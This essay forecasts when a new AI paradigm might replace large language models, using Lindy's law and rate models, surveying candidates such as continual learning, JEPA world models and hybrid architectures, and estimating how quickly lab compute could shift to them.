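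Capsule networks, which appeared in 2017, the same year as the transformer, were meant to handle rotated objects and the way parts fit together better than convolutional networks do. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's own AI chips. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases like this, in which the available hardware determines which ideas succeed, regardless of their merit. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have done well on chips that suited them.

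Reinforcement learning in games had far more support. AlphaStar and the Dota 2 system were among the largest training runs of 2019, and many researchers saw this work as the most likely route to general intelligence. Text prediction overtook it within a year. Reinforcement learning later returned as a component of reasoning models, so a method that has been overtaken can still contribute to a later paradigm.

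Proposed replacements for the transformer have fared no better so far. The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet on whether a transformer-like model would still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. On the prediction market Manifold, traders in *Is attention all you need?* at one point gave the transformer a 64% chance, and 16 forecasters answering a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus gave it 90%. As of December 2026, most leading models still use the transformer.

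Prominent candidates have thus failed at least as often as they have succeeded, and it is hard to tell in advance which will succeed. Any list of failures drawn up in 1975 or 2005 would have included neural networks. So the existence of a plausible candidate for the next paradigm is weak evidence that a new paradigm is about to arrive.

### Lindy's law

Alexander's estimate uses only elapsed time and ignores causes. It relies on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the intuition with a geyser. If a visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that this one last erupted ten minutes ago, they can reasonably expect another eruption soon. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an extraordinary coincidence.

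To make this exact, let *a* be the number of years since the last paradigm began and *T* the total number of years until the next one. Assume that the present is a random moment in that period, so that the fraction already elapsed, *a*/*T*, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The wait will exceed *t* more years if *T* is greater than *a* + *t*, which is the same as saying that the elapsed fraction is below *a*/(*a* + *t*). Hence

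P(wait > t) = a/(a + t)

Setting this to one half gives a median wait of *a*, and setting it to three quarters gives a 25% chance of an arrival within *a*/3. The transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for something as big is nine years, with a 25% chance within three. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, so the median wait for something as big as that is 16 years, with a 25% chance within a little over five. His estimate of a one in four chance within three to five years comes from these two results. The same formula also gives a 25% chance that the wait is longer than 3*a*, which is 27 years for something as big as the transformer and 48 for something as big as deep learning.

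The formula can also be derived without assuming a random moment. Suppose that paradigms arrive at a constant rate λ, so that the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−λt). As Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, explains, someone who knows λ gains nothing from knowing the elapsed time, because the expected wait is the same after one year as after fifty. But suppose λ is unknown and all rates seem equally likely at first. Then *a* years without an arrival count against the high rates, and the probability density for λ becomes a·e^(−λa). Averaging over it gives

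∫ a·e^(−λa)·e^(−λt) dλ = a/(a + t)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. The law is therefore a statement about ignorance. The paradigm need not be getting any sturdier with age, because what changes is the forecaster's estimate of the rate. *Survival Times and Probabilities* adds that prior knowledge can work like extra years of age. Someone whose background knowledge is worth *w* years would replace *a* with *a* + *w* throughout.

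Ord describes a test of this reasoning by the astrophysicist Richard Gott, who used it in 1993 to predict how long 44 Broadway plays would run. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% ranges. But the ranges are very wide. For the transformer, the equivalent range for the remaining wait is 12 weeks to 351 years.

Ord also shows why a good record is weaker evidence for Lindy's law than it seems. A forecaster who always predicts that something will last as long again as it already has will guess too low throughout the first half of its life and too high throughout the second, so the errors balance whatever the true pattern is. Alexander's list, for example, has a 43-year gap between multi-layer networks in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. Lindy's law would have put the next paradigm in 1969 if applied in 1968, and in 2051 if applied in 2009.

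The formula also doesn't account for changed conditions. By 2009 researchers had begun training neural networks on GPUs, which removed much of the obstacle that had held deep learning back, but the formula would have given the same result without GPUs.

### Where the clock starts

*Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* raises the question of how users of Lindy's law should define the thing whose age they are counting, and a forecast for AI depends largely on that definition.

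| Clock starts with | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Chatbots tuned with human feedback (2022) | 4 years | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

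These are forecasts of different things. Another advance the size of reasoning models is probably close, but it would be one more addition to LLMs and wouldn't help someone who thinks LLMs are the wrong approach. A forecast for a successor to LLMs should count from 2017 or earlier. Moving the start of deep learning to 2012, which fits Sevilla, Heim and colleagues' data equally well, brings the 25% point forward by only eight months.

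People also recognise paradigms late. In 2017 the transformer was a good translation system, and its wider importance became clear only with GPT-3, three years later. If recognition still takes about three years, then in 2026 we can safely say only that no new paradigm appeared between 2017 and 2023. The paper that starts the next one may already exist. That makes an early date somewhat more likely than the table implies, though a forecast of AGI would still have to allow time for researchers to show that the idea works.

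### A constant rate

Lindy's law assumes that nothing is known about how often paradigms arrive, but history provides a few dates. Ord notes that once a forecaster has data on other lifespans, the simple formula no longer holds in general. Two advances of the right size, deep learning and the transformer, have arrived in the 16 years since 2010, or one every eight years. If that rate is constant and arrivals are independent, the expected number in ten years is 1.25. The chance of at least one is

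1 − e^(−1.25) ≈ 71%

and the chance of at least two, which matters if AGI is more than one big idea away, is

1 − e^(−1.25) × (1 + 1.25) ≈ 36%

The constant-rate model gives a 31% chance of at least one successor within three years, compared with 25% under Lindy's law. The gap widens over longer periods. The chance of a successor within 20 years is 92% under the constant-rate model and 69% under Lindy's law.

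One can also combine them by treating the rate of arrivals as unknown and counting the transformer's arrival as evidence about it. Counting from 2010, with one arrival since, the chance of waiting more than *t* years is (16/(16 + t))². The median wait is 6.6 years, and the chance of an arrival within ten years is 62%.

The weak point of this estimate is that it starts counting in 2010, when an advance arrived, which makes advances look frequent. Starting in 1967 gives the same two advances in 59 years, and the chance of at least one in the next ten years falls to 29%, and of at least two to 5%. Even if 2010 is the right starting point, two advances are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from one every two years to one every 66.

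The history of deep learning helps to choose between the windows. The evidence suggests that the gap before 2010 was mostly a wait for chips and data. If so, that gap is a poor guide to a world full of AI data centres, and the recent rate is a better one. But a successor might depend on an idea that is hard to think of even with good equipment, in which case another long gap is possible.

### More researchers, harder ideas

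A constant rate of paradigm change would be surprising in a field that has grown so fast. *Position* (2024), a paper on the value of publishing failed experiments, cites a count in which the number of AI papers per month doubled about every 23 months and passed 4,000 in 2023. If that pace has continued, monthly output has risen about 26-fold since the transformer was introduced. Alexander therefore expects the next paradigm sooner than Lindy's law implies, and sooner still once AI systems contribute to the search.

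The usual counterargument is that researchers find the easy ideas first. *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022) summarises the best-known evidence, from the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors. They found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in 1971. They also found that research productivity across the whole economy halves every 13 years. These findings are contested. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity, which do not rise and fall together, and notes objections that ideas are getting easier to produce or that the measurements are flawed.

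Even taken at face value, a halving of research productivity every 13 years is far too slow to cancel a doubling of AI papers every 23 months. If papers measured effort, and AI ideas became harder to find at Bloom's rate, the output of ideas would still double about every 27 months. The record since 2017 looks nothing like that. Assuming steady doubling, about 96% of all AI papers have appeared since the transformer, but they have yet to replace either the transformer or deep learning, whose founding papers are in the earlier 4%.

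Part of the explanation is that papers are a poor measure of the search for a successor, since most refine or apply existing methods. *Position* argues that researchers also waste effort repeating one another's failures, because hardly anyone publishes negative results. Hooker adds that as chipmakers tune their products to today's networks, testing anything unusual becomes more expensive. Still, these problems seem unlikely to cancel a 26-fold increase, so the difficulty of finding big ideas in AI has probably grown much faster than Bloom's average. Alexander says that growth in the number of researchers usually keeps the time between advances about constant. The evidence fits that better than his expectation of a speed-up, at least for research done by people.

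LLMs have steadily become more efficient, but this may be weak evidence of how often new ideas arrive. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found no clear slowdown after the transformer. However, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023: the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order, and a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling. Both save a larger fraction of compute in larger training runs, so measured efficiency can keep improving steadily for years as developers train bigger models, even without new ideas.

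A small group can still have enough compute to find the next idea, even if only a large lab has enough to show how valuable it is. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of two leading models had used. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight modern GPUs. The first transformer took about a 250th of GPT-2's compute.

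### Would it be the right paradigm?

Everything so far concerns an advance as large as the transformer or deep learning, which is not necessarily the one AGI requires. The next paradigm might make models much cheaper to train, or much better at controlling robots, without supplying what LLMs lack for AGI.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that AGI needs a learning algorithm like that of the human cortex, the outer part of the brain, which uses one basic design to learn to do science, run companies or pilot an unfamiliar robot. The brain proves that such an algorithm exists. But people have looked for it for decades, at a cost of billions of dollars, and every large advance in that time has been something else. If the search began with the first neural networks about 70 years ago, Lindy's law gives it a one in eight chance of success in the next ten years. Byrnes is more optimistic and guesses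 that AGI will take 5 to 25 years. He has reason to be, since for most of those 70 years researchers had neither the computers nor the neuroscience to test their theories properly.

A milder sceptic, who agrees with LeCun that AGI will come from deep learning but not from LLMs, faces a similar problem. This sceptic thinks the last big advance led the wrong way, and so counts only one of the two advances since 2010 as a step towards AGI. One useful advance every 16 years gives a 46% chance of another within ten years. The 71% estimate counts both advances, so the sceptic can't consistently use it.

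However, a weakness that keeps AI out of valuable work attracts money and researchers' attention, so the next advance is more likely than a random one to address something LLMs visibly lack. How much more likely is uncertain, because past successes came from work with other goals, such as Google's transformer, which was built for translation, and GPUs, which were built for games.

The right figure also depends on which limit stops LLM scaling. 71% is a reasonable starting point if the limit is a shortage of data or poor returns, but even 46% may be too high if it is a missing ability.

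## Which possible successors exist, and how far have they come?

Alexander is right that the labs already have proposals for new paradigms. Researchers are working on at least five families of ideas, and most of them produced good results in 2025 and 2026. The ideas that work best so far add to LLMs. Those that would replace LLMs have succeeded mainly in games, simulations and short robot tasks, and none can yet do the programming, mathematics and office work that LLMs do.

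### Continual learning

Continual learning aims to build systems that get better at a job by doing it. The obvious method is to keep training an LLM's weights on each day's work, but this causes catastrophic forgetting. The same weights hold many skills, so adjusting them for a new task damages old skills. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) sorts the traditional remedies into three groups. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training. Regularisation discourages changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. Architecture-based methods freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task. All three get harder to sustain over a long working life, because the store of examples keeps growing, the weights become too rigid to learn much, or the network keeps growing.

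Letting a model keep notes is easier than updating its weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Mistral Large, an LLM from the French company Mistral, attempted 97 tasks four times each. It succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without a memory, 10.3% with a memory of its own experience, and 17.0% with a memory of instructions. Its success rate was highest, at 28.9%, when it used notes that a different model, Anthropic's Sonnet, had built up. How much the notes help evidently depends on which model writes them, so this kind of continual learning should improve as LLMs do.

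Notes don't suit every kind of change. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several methods on new subjects, changing facts and tasks that build on earlier ones. Methods that work through the prompt adapted quickly to each stage but did worse on later tasks. Compressing the context saved compute but didn't improve learning much. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best, though noisy rewards easily disrupted it. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) also found that changing the weights helped. Their system stores an agent's past attempts and trains on them repeatedly while the agent works. It forgot less and carried more over to later tasks than a model that relied on its context, but they tested it on only one adversarial task.

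Alexander's claim holds up best for this family, because a lab can try most of these methods on models it already has. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents another way for LLMs to retain knowledge. 极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026) reports that an OpenAI co-founder and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, are betting on continual learning. None of these studies shows a system that keeps improving for months, as a new employee does. That problem remains unsolved, and only a system that solved it would be a plausible successor.

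### How JEPA works

A world model lets a system predict the results of actions before taking them. Many world models are generative, meaning they predict the future as images or video. LeCun considers this a mistake because a model that predicts every pixel has to guess the position of every leaf on a tree, which is impossible and seldom matters. In 2022 he proposed an alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of the future and learns what to include in that summary.

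Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a version simple enough to follow step by step. One of its tasks is Push-T, in which a simulated agent pushes a block into a target position. A network called the encoder turns each video frame into a list of 192 numbers, known as an embedding. A second network, the predictor, takes the embeddings of recent frames and the agent's action, and calculates what the next embedding should be, ẑ. The encoder then processes the real next frame, which gives the actual embedding, z. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance between the two:

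prediction loss = ‖ẑ − z‖²

The model never has to generate the next frame. If flickering light makes part of the image unpredictable, the encoder can lower the loss by leaving out the flicker.

This freedom creates a problem that LLMs don't have, which researchers call collapse. The correct next token comes from the text, and an LLM can't change it. In a JEPA, the encoder produces the target as well as the input. If the encoder turned every frame into 192 zeros, the predictor could always output 192 zeros, and the loss would be zero even though the model had learned nothing.

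LeWorldModel prevents collapse with a second term:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · SIGReg

SIGReg measures how far a batch of embeddings is from an evenly spread cloud, in which the values along any direction follow a standard bell curve. Because testing the cloud's shape directly in 192 dimensions is impractical, the algorithm projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions, tests each projection for a bell curve and averages the results. A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies this shortcut, since a cloud that has the right shape along every direction also has the right shape overall. Embeddings that are all zeros fail every test, so the collapsed solution gets a large penalty despite its perfect predictions. To lower the total loss, the encoder has to keep different frames apart and make the differences between them predictable. Only the weight λ needs tuning, whereas the closest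 earlier method had six such settings.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) used an older remedy in *V-JEPA 2*. They hid parts of a video and trained the predictor to fill in the missing embeddings. The targets came from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights were a slow-moving average of the first copy's, so training could not directly adjust it to make the targets easier to predict. This method works in practice, but Maes and colleagues point out that it has little theoretical support.

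To act, a JEPA needs an image of the goal. The encoder turns the current view and the goal image into embeddings, and a search procedure proposes many sequences of actions. The predictor predicts the embedding that each sequence would lead to. The procedure keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal's embedding, varies them and repeats. The agent then carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

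### What JEPA has achieved

The best-known test on real robots used V-JEPA 2. Assran and colleagues trained its billion-parameter encoder on more than a million hours of internet video, then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. They tested the model on arms in two labs that weren't in the training data. The model picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained to imitate human operators, succeeded in 15% and 10%. Cosmos, a generative world model, failed at both tasks and took four minutes to plan each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

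These tasks are short, and each figure comes from 20 trials or fewer. The researchers also had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the gripper holding the cup, and try several camera positions before one worked. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) made progress on longer plans by training the world model together with a policy that proposes actions. Success on long tasks rose from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs to 46.2%, and success on tasks involving a lot of contact with objects rose from 28.6% to 89.7%.

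Small JEPAs are brittle. *stable-worldmodel* (2026) tested LeWorldModel, a small JEPA, on the Push-T task and found that its success rate fell from 50.8% to 12% when the block had a different shape, and to 6% when the background had a different colour. The last result is a serious problem for a method whose main claimed advantage is that it ignores irrelevant detail. A likely reason is that the background never changed during training, so the encoder didn't learn to ignore it.

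More varied training seems to help. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested planning with several large video encoders on corrupted or partly covered images. V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 episodes, an encoder trained mainly by contrasting examples completed 12, and one trained to reconstruct pixels completed one. Predicting embeddings therefore appears to work better than predicting pixels here, at least once the encoder has seen a great deal of video. Letting the model keep learning also helps. When *JEPA-TTT* (2026) rotated the directions of the agent's controls in Push-T, a frozen JEPA scored 0.08 and a version that kept updating its weights scored 0.49. *AdaJEPA* (2026) describes a lighter form of adaptation, with one small update each time the system replans, but that method scored only 0.12 on the rotated controls.

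V-JEPA 2 was trained with far less compute than a leading LLM. By its developers' figures, the training would have taken a single A100 chip about seven years. Even at the chip's full rated speed, that is about 7 × 10²² FLOP, less than a quarter of what GPT-3 used and about a 300th of the estimate for GPT-4. The evidence on whether more compute would help is encouraging but limited. Eleven times as many videos, a model three times the size, longer training and higher-resolution images together raised average accuracy on six recognition tests from 84.2% to 88.2%.

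It is also hard to tell how well a JEPA is doing while it trains. LLM developers can compare pretraining loss between models that use the same test text and tokens, and can extrapolate it to larger runs. A JEPA's loss is a distance between embeddings, and the scale of those embeddings varies from model to model. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) found that a model's accuracy one step ahead is a poor guide to how well it plans, and *stable-worldmodel* reports much the same for prediction error over whole trajectories. Without a reliable measure to extrapolate, a lab would have to guess how much a run a hundred times larger would help.

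World models like LeWorldModel have some theoretical support. *GURU* (2026) summarises proofs that a world model with the same kind of regulariser recovers the true variables of a system if the system's rules stay the same and random disturbances are additive. A sliding block may come close to meeting these conditions, but a company or a market does not.

LeCun wants world models to replace LLMs as the route to human-level AI, but most of the working systems combine the two. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM to answer questions about videos, and the combined system scored highest among models of about 8 billion parameters on several tests. They also suggest aligning the robot version with a language model so that people can give it goals in words. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes a system that adds V-JEPA features to an existing model for controlling robots through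 language. *GURU* uses a JEPA as one bounded component of a larger system. AMI Labs, which LeCun founded to pursue world models as a replacement for LLMs, had about a dozen staff and no product in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), which describes the company's research agenda as one that will take years.

Work on generative world models also continues. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduces a model pretrained on text, images, video and 3D scenes, which can produce a minute of video from a few pictures. It is a transformer, and the company says it improves with more training compute. If generative models like this prove good enough for planning, world models may be another extension of the current approach.

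### Learning mainly from experience

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, argue that AI is running out of useful things to learn from people. They want agents that act in the world over long periods and learn from what happens. The reward would come from measurable consequences, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results, instead of a person's opinion of the agent's answer.

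This approach has beaten human experts at Go, chess and StarCraft II. Outside games, the essay's main example is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by trial and error, with software checking each one. But it also started from a pretrained language model. RLVR applies the same idea to reasoning models, so the labs already do much of what Silver and Sutton recommend.

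LLMs still depend on human data because exploring without it is hard. In Go, a beginner program that plays against itself wins half its games, so it always has something to learn from. Most useful work doesn't provide such regular feedback. If a task takes 20 correct choices in a row, with ten options each time, an agent that acts at random succeeds about once in 10²⁰ attempts. A pretrained LLM solves this by making sensible first attempts. This is a strong reason to expect that learning from experience will continue to be built on LLMs, even if it comes to supply most of the system's skill.

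Feedback from the real world is also slow. Fallah and colleagues note that an agent at work can't reset its environment and retry the same situation, whereas a game-playing program can do so millions of times. An agent that learns for years also has to avoid forgetting. In September 2026, researchers at the University of Alberta, where Sutton works, were still trying to find a sound mathematical basis for this, according to 雷峰网's *强化学习大本营新作*.

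The main unknown is therefore how much experience an agent of this kind would need for open-ended work. None has learned a profession without starting from a language model, so there is no result to compare with an LLM's and no sensible way to estimate the compute.

### Algorithms modelled on the brain

Byrnes proposes the most radical change, a cortex-like algorithm that starts out random and can learn almost anything. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that it must be fairly simple. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar repeating units, and the design of the whole brain must fit in the genome. Evolution also had little time to change the brain after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet humans used the same brain to invent farming and computers. Byrnes also expects the algorithm to need very little compute.

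The algorithm is missing. "Nobody knows how it works," Byrnes writes. There are dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and the simulations that support some of them are toy models with no practical use, so there is nothing to compare with an LLM. Existing brain-inspired networks are often only loosely based on the brain. In 2025 the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has only 27 million parameters, scored 40.3% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini. The organisation behind the test then found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well in the same training set-up, so the brain-like structure wasn't responsible for most of the result.

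One objection is that somebody would have found such a powerful algorithm by now. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years, but replies that some do, and that large rewards don't guarantee quick answers. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture from 1859 that was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, despite a million-dollar prize. The example supports his point that an answer can stay hidden for a long time, but it doesn't help predict when this algorithm will be found. Of the five families, this is the one for which Alexander's claim is plainly false, since no lab is known to have a brain-like algorithm waiting to be tried.

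### Other network designs

The remaining candidates still predict text but change the network that does it. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the comparisons. Recurrent and state-space networks read in order and keep a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length. At 32,000 tokens, the kind of full attention layer that *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines needs 485 times as much memory as the recurrent layer the paper uses.

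Recurrent networks and transformers fail at different tasks. Merrill and colleagues trained small models to track the values of five variables as a program repeatedly swapped them. The recurrent network stayed almost perfectly accurate however many swaps there were, while the transformer soon began making mistakes. When the task was to look up one entry in a long list, the transformer succeeded and the recurrent network struggled, because the list didn't fit in its summary of the input. A hybrid with both kinds of layer could do both tasks, as well as a combined task that neither of the other models could do.

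They then compared a hybrid with Olmo 3, an open transformer, in one of the best-controlled tests of its kind. Each model had about 7 billion parameters and trained on up to about 6 trillion tokens, using roughly 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, a little less than GPT-3. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. It was also much better with long documents, scoring 85.0 against 70.9 on a test with 64,000 tokens of text. The two were close on programming and mathematics.

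Diffusion language models depart further from conventional language models. They start with a passage in which every token is hidden and fill it in over several rounds, many tokens at a time. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu et al., 2025) describes one with 8 billion parameters that roughly matched Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. Google DeepMind's experimental Gemini Diffusion, from May 2025, wrote almost 1,500 tokens a second. It was about as good at programming as a small conventional Gemini model, but worse at science questions.

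All of these are still LLMs, since they learn by predicting text. Hybrids are already in general use. Merrill and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, but add that researchers don't yet agree on whether the gains justify the cost and risk of switching.

### Why has nothing clearly beaten the transformer?

If better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every 7.5 months, as one estimate quoted earlier suggests, the hybrid's compute saving of 35% to 49% equals five to seven months of ordinary progress. The transformer's lead over the LSTM was far larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss and a 29th to reach a lower one, so its advantage grew as models improved.

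Whether the hybrid's advantage also grows is less clear. Merrill and colleagues fitted a scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They could not distinguish the exponents of the two designs statistically. When they set both exponents to 0.22, the only clear difference was in B, at 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. To bring the last term down to the same value, the transformer needs

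(94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.77

times as much text. That is a constant saving at every scale. Their projections without fixed exponents have the saving in text rise from 1.3-fold at 1 billion parameters to 1.9-fold at 70 billion, but these extrapolate from models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

One explanation for such near ties is that the architecture no longer matters much. The LSTM had serious faults. It was slow to train because it processed one token after another, and it lost information from earlier in the text. Once a design trains efficiently on parallel chips and can retrieve earlier input, fixing its remaining weaknesses brings modest gains. The shell game supports this explanation, because transformers do very badly at it when there are many swaps, yet fixing that made little difference to programming scores. Work on JEPA also supports it. V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel are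 both built from transformers, and Maes and colleagues got competitive results after replacing their encoder with an older convolutional network.

Another explanation is that all these models learn to predict the same sort of text, so they approach the same minimum loss and lack whatever the text lacks. If so, differences between designs should show up when text is scarce, and there are signs that they do. *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (2026) compares a recurrent transformer with a conventional one twice as deep, using the same amount of training compute for each. In the largest runs, the recurrent model came within 0.001 bits per byte of the other's loss after training on only half as much text. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues found that diffusion models overtake ordinary LLMs when compute is plentiful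 and both must reuse the same limited data. Designs that only match ordinary LLMs today could become valuable if good text runs out.

The comparisons are also somewhat unfair to newer architectures. Developers have spent nine years tuning transformers, and Merrill and colleagues deliberately kept most of Olmo 3's training settings for their hybrid. A slightly better scaling exponent could go unnoticed at 7 billion parameters.

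Still, under either explanation, another network trained on the same task would probably lack whatever abilities LLMs lack. A successor with those abilities would have to learn from something different, as the other four families do.

The table puts the families in order of maturity.

| Family | Furthest stage by late 2026 | Replaces LLMs or attaches? | Main unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other network designs | Hybrids in general use | A new kind of LLM | Gains beyond efficiency |
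| Continual learning | Memory in use; weight updates in small studies | Attaches; might replace if learning lasted for months | Forgetting |
| Learning from experience | Superhuman at games; part of reasoning models | Mostly attaches | Exploration and rewards in open-ended work |
| World models, including JEPA | Short robot tasks in the lab | Meant to replace; mostly attaches so far | Brittleness and long plans |
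| Algorithms modelled on the brain | Competing theories and toy simulations | Would replace | The algorithm is unknown |

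## How quickly could computing power be moved to a new method?

Nobody has yet trained a possible replacement for LLMs with close to the compute used for a leading LLM. If such a method looked likely to replace them, its developers would want to train it at full scale, and Alexander thinks they could do so almost immediately. He argues on Astral Codex Ten that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent building up scale. Labs now have that scale, so in his view one that found a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

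This account of the past is only partly right, because the labs spent much of those five years finding out what was worth scaling. The claim about the future could still be right, depending on how much compute a lab has, how much of it the lab could free up, and whether a different method could use it.

### A lifetime of computation in two hours

Take a cluster of 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. No training run keeps its chips fully busy, so suppose this one gets 40% of their peak speed. The cluster then performs

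100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

One rough estimate of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. The cluster would finish that in about two hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed, would take about 29 days.

Neither run would be expensive for a leading lab. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that renting a chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour. At those prices, the human-lifetime run would cost roughly $310,000 to $625,000, and the larger run $104 million to $208 million.

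The largest data centre in the world had 100,000 chips of this kind in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months since then, and projected that SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 would reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in July 2026. At the same 40% utilisation, a site that size would complete the human-lifetime computation in 11 minutes and the 10²⁶ FLOP in under three days. The 100,000-chip site in the example is fairly ordinary by 2026 standards. It is not much bigger than Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, which has about 81,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

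A lab could rarely use a whole site for one run, though. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that operators can divide a data centre among many jobs and users, and at least three companies already use Colossus 2.

### Idle chips and failed experiments

The assumption of 40% utilization is generous. For the slightly restricted version of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China, Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% in pretraining and 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, where the model must keep generating attempts and the chips spend more time waiting. At 15%, the run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 77 days, and at 5% it takes nearly eight months. A successor that learned by acting would probably be at the lower end.

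A bigger omission is the work before the final run. Developers try out ideas at small scale, generate data, and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for only 9.6% of it. If a new method needed experiments in the same proportion, the whole programme, including the 29-day final run, would occupy all 100,000 chips for ten months. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the spending overstates the number of operations, but the idle chips are still unavailable for other work.

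Colossus 2 could in principle run the whole programme in four weeks, but researchers have to see the result of one experiment before they can design the next, and more chips don't change that.

The share spent on final runs might well be lower for a new paradigm, because the first company to scale it would have nobody to follow. A company that follows others can skip experiments whose answers it already knows, so it should spend a larger share on final runs. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern at two smaller Chinese companies and considered the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, which fits the pattern, but Z.ai's was 12.3%, close to OpenAI's.

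### How much compute could a lab free?

A company could most easily take compute for a new method from its R&D, because that compute isn't committed to customers. R&D took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, when running models for users (inference) cost $1.8 billion, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. By 2025 the split between R&D and inference was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

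The newest figures come from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, with serving customers estimated at less than a third of it. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, cites the same prospectus for a $2.4 billion cost of revenue and $9.7 billion of R&D spending on computing and infrastructure, which would put the customers' share at about a fifth. The two totals differ, perhaps because they cover different items, and the smaller one is more consistent with the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter. On either set of figures, R&D accounts for well over half of the spending.

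Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Half of that, about 870,000, equals nearly nine of the clusters in the example. To use that entire half for a new method, OpenAI would have had to stop work on its next LLMs, and no lab would do that because of a few promising experiments.

A lab could move to a new method without taking chips from existing projects, as long as its supply of chips kept growing. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, doubling every six months. A lab growing at that pace could give all its newly installed chips to the new method and have half its compute on it six months later. Anthropic's spending on compute has also been growing fourfold a year, and came to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Epoch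 AI notes that companies kept building data centres while the growth of training runs slowed, so there is also some spare capacity.

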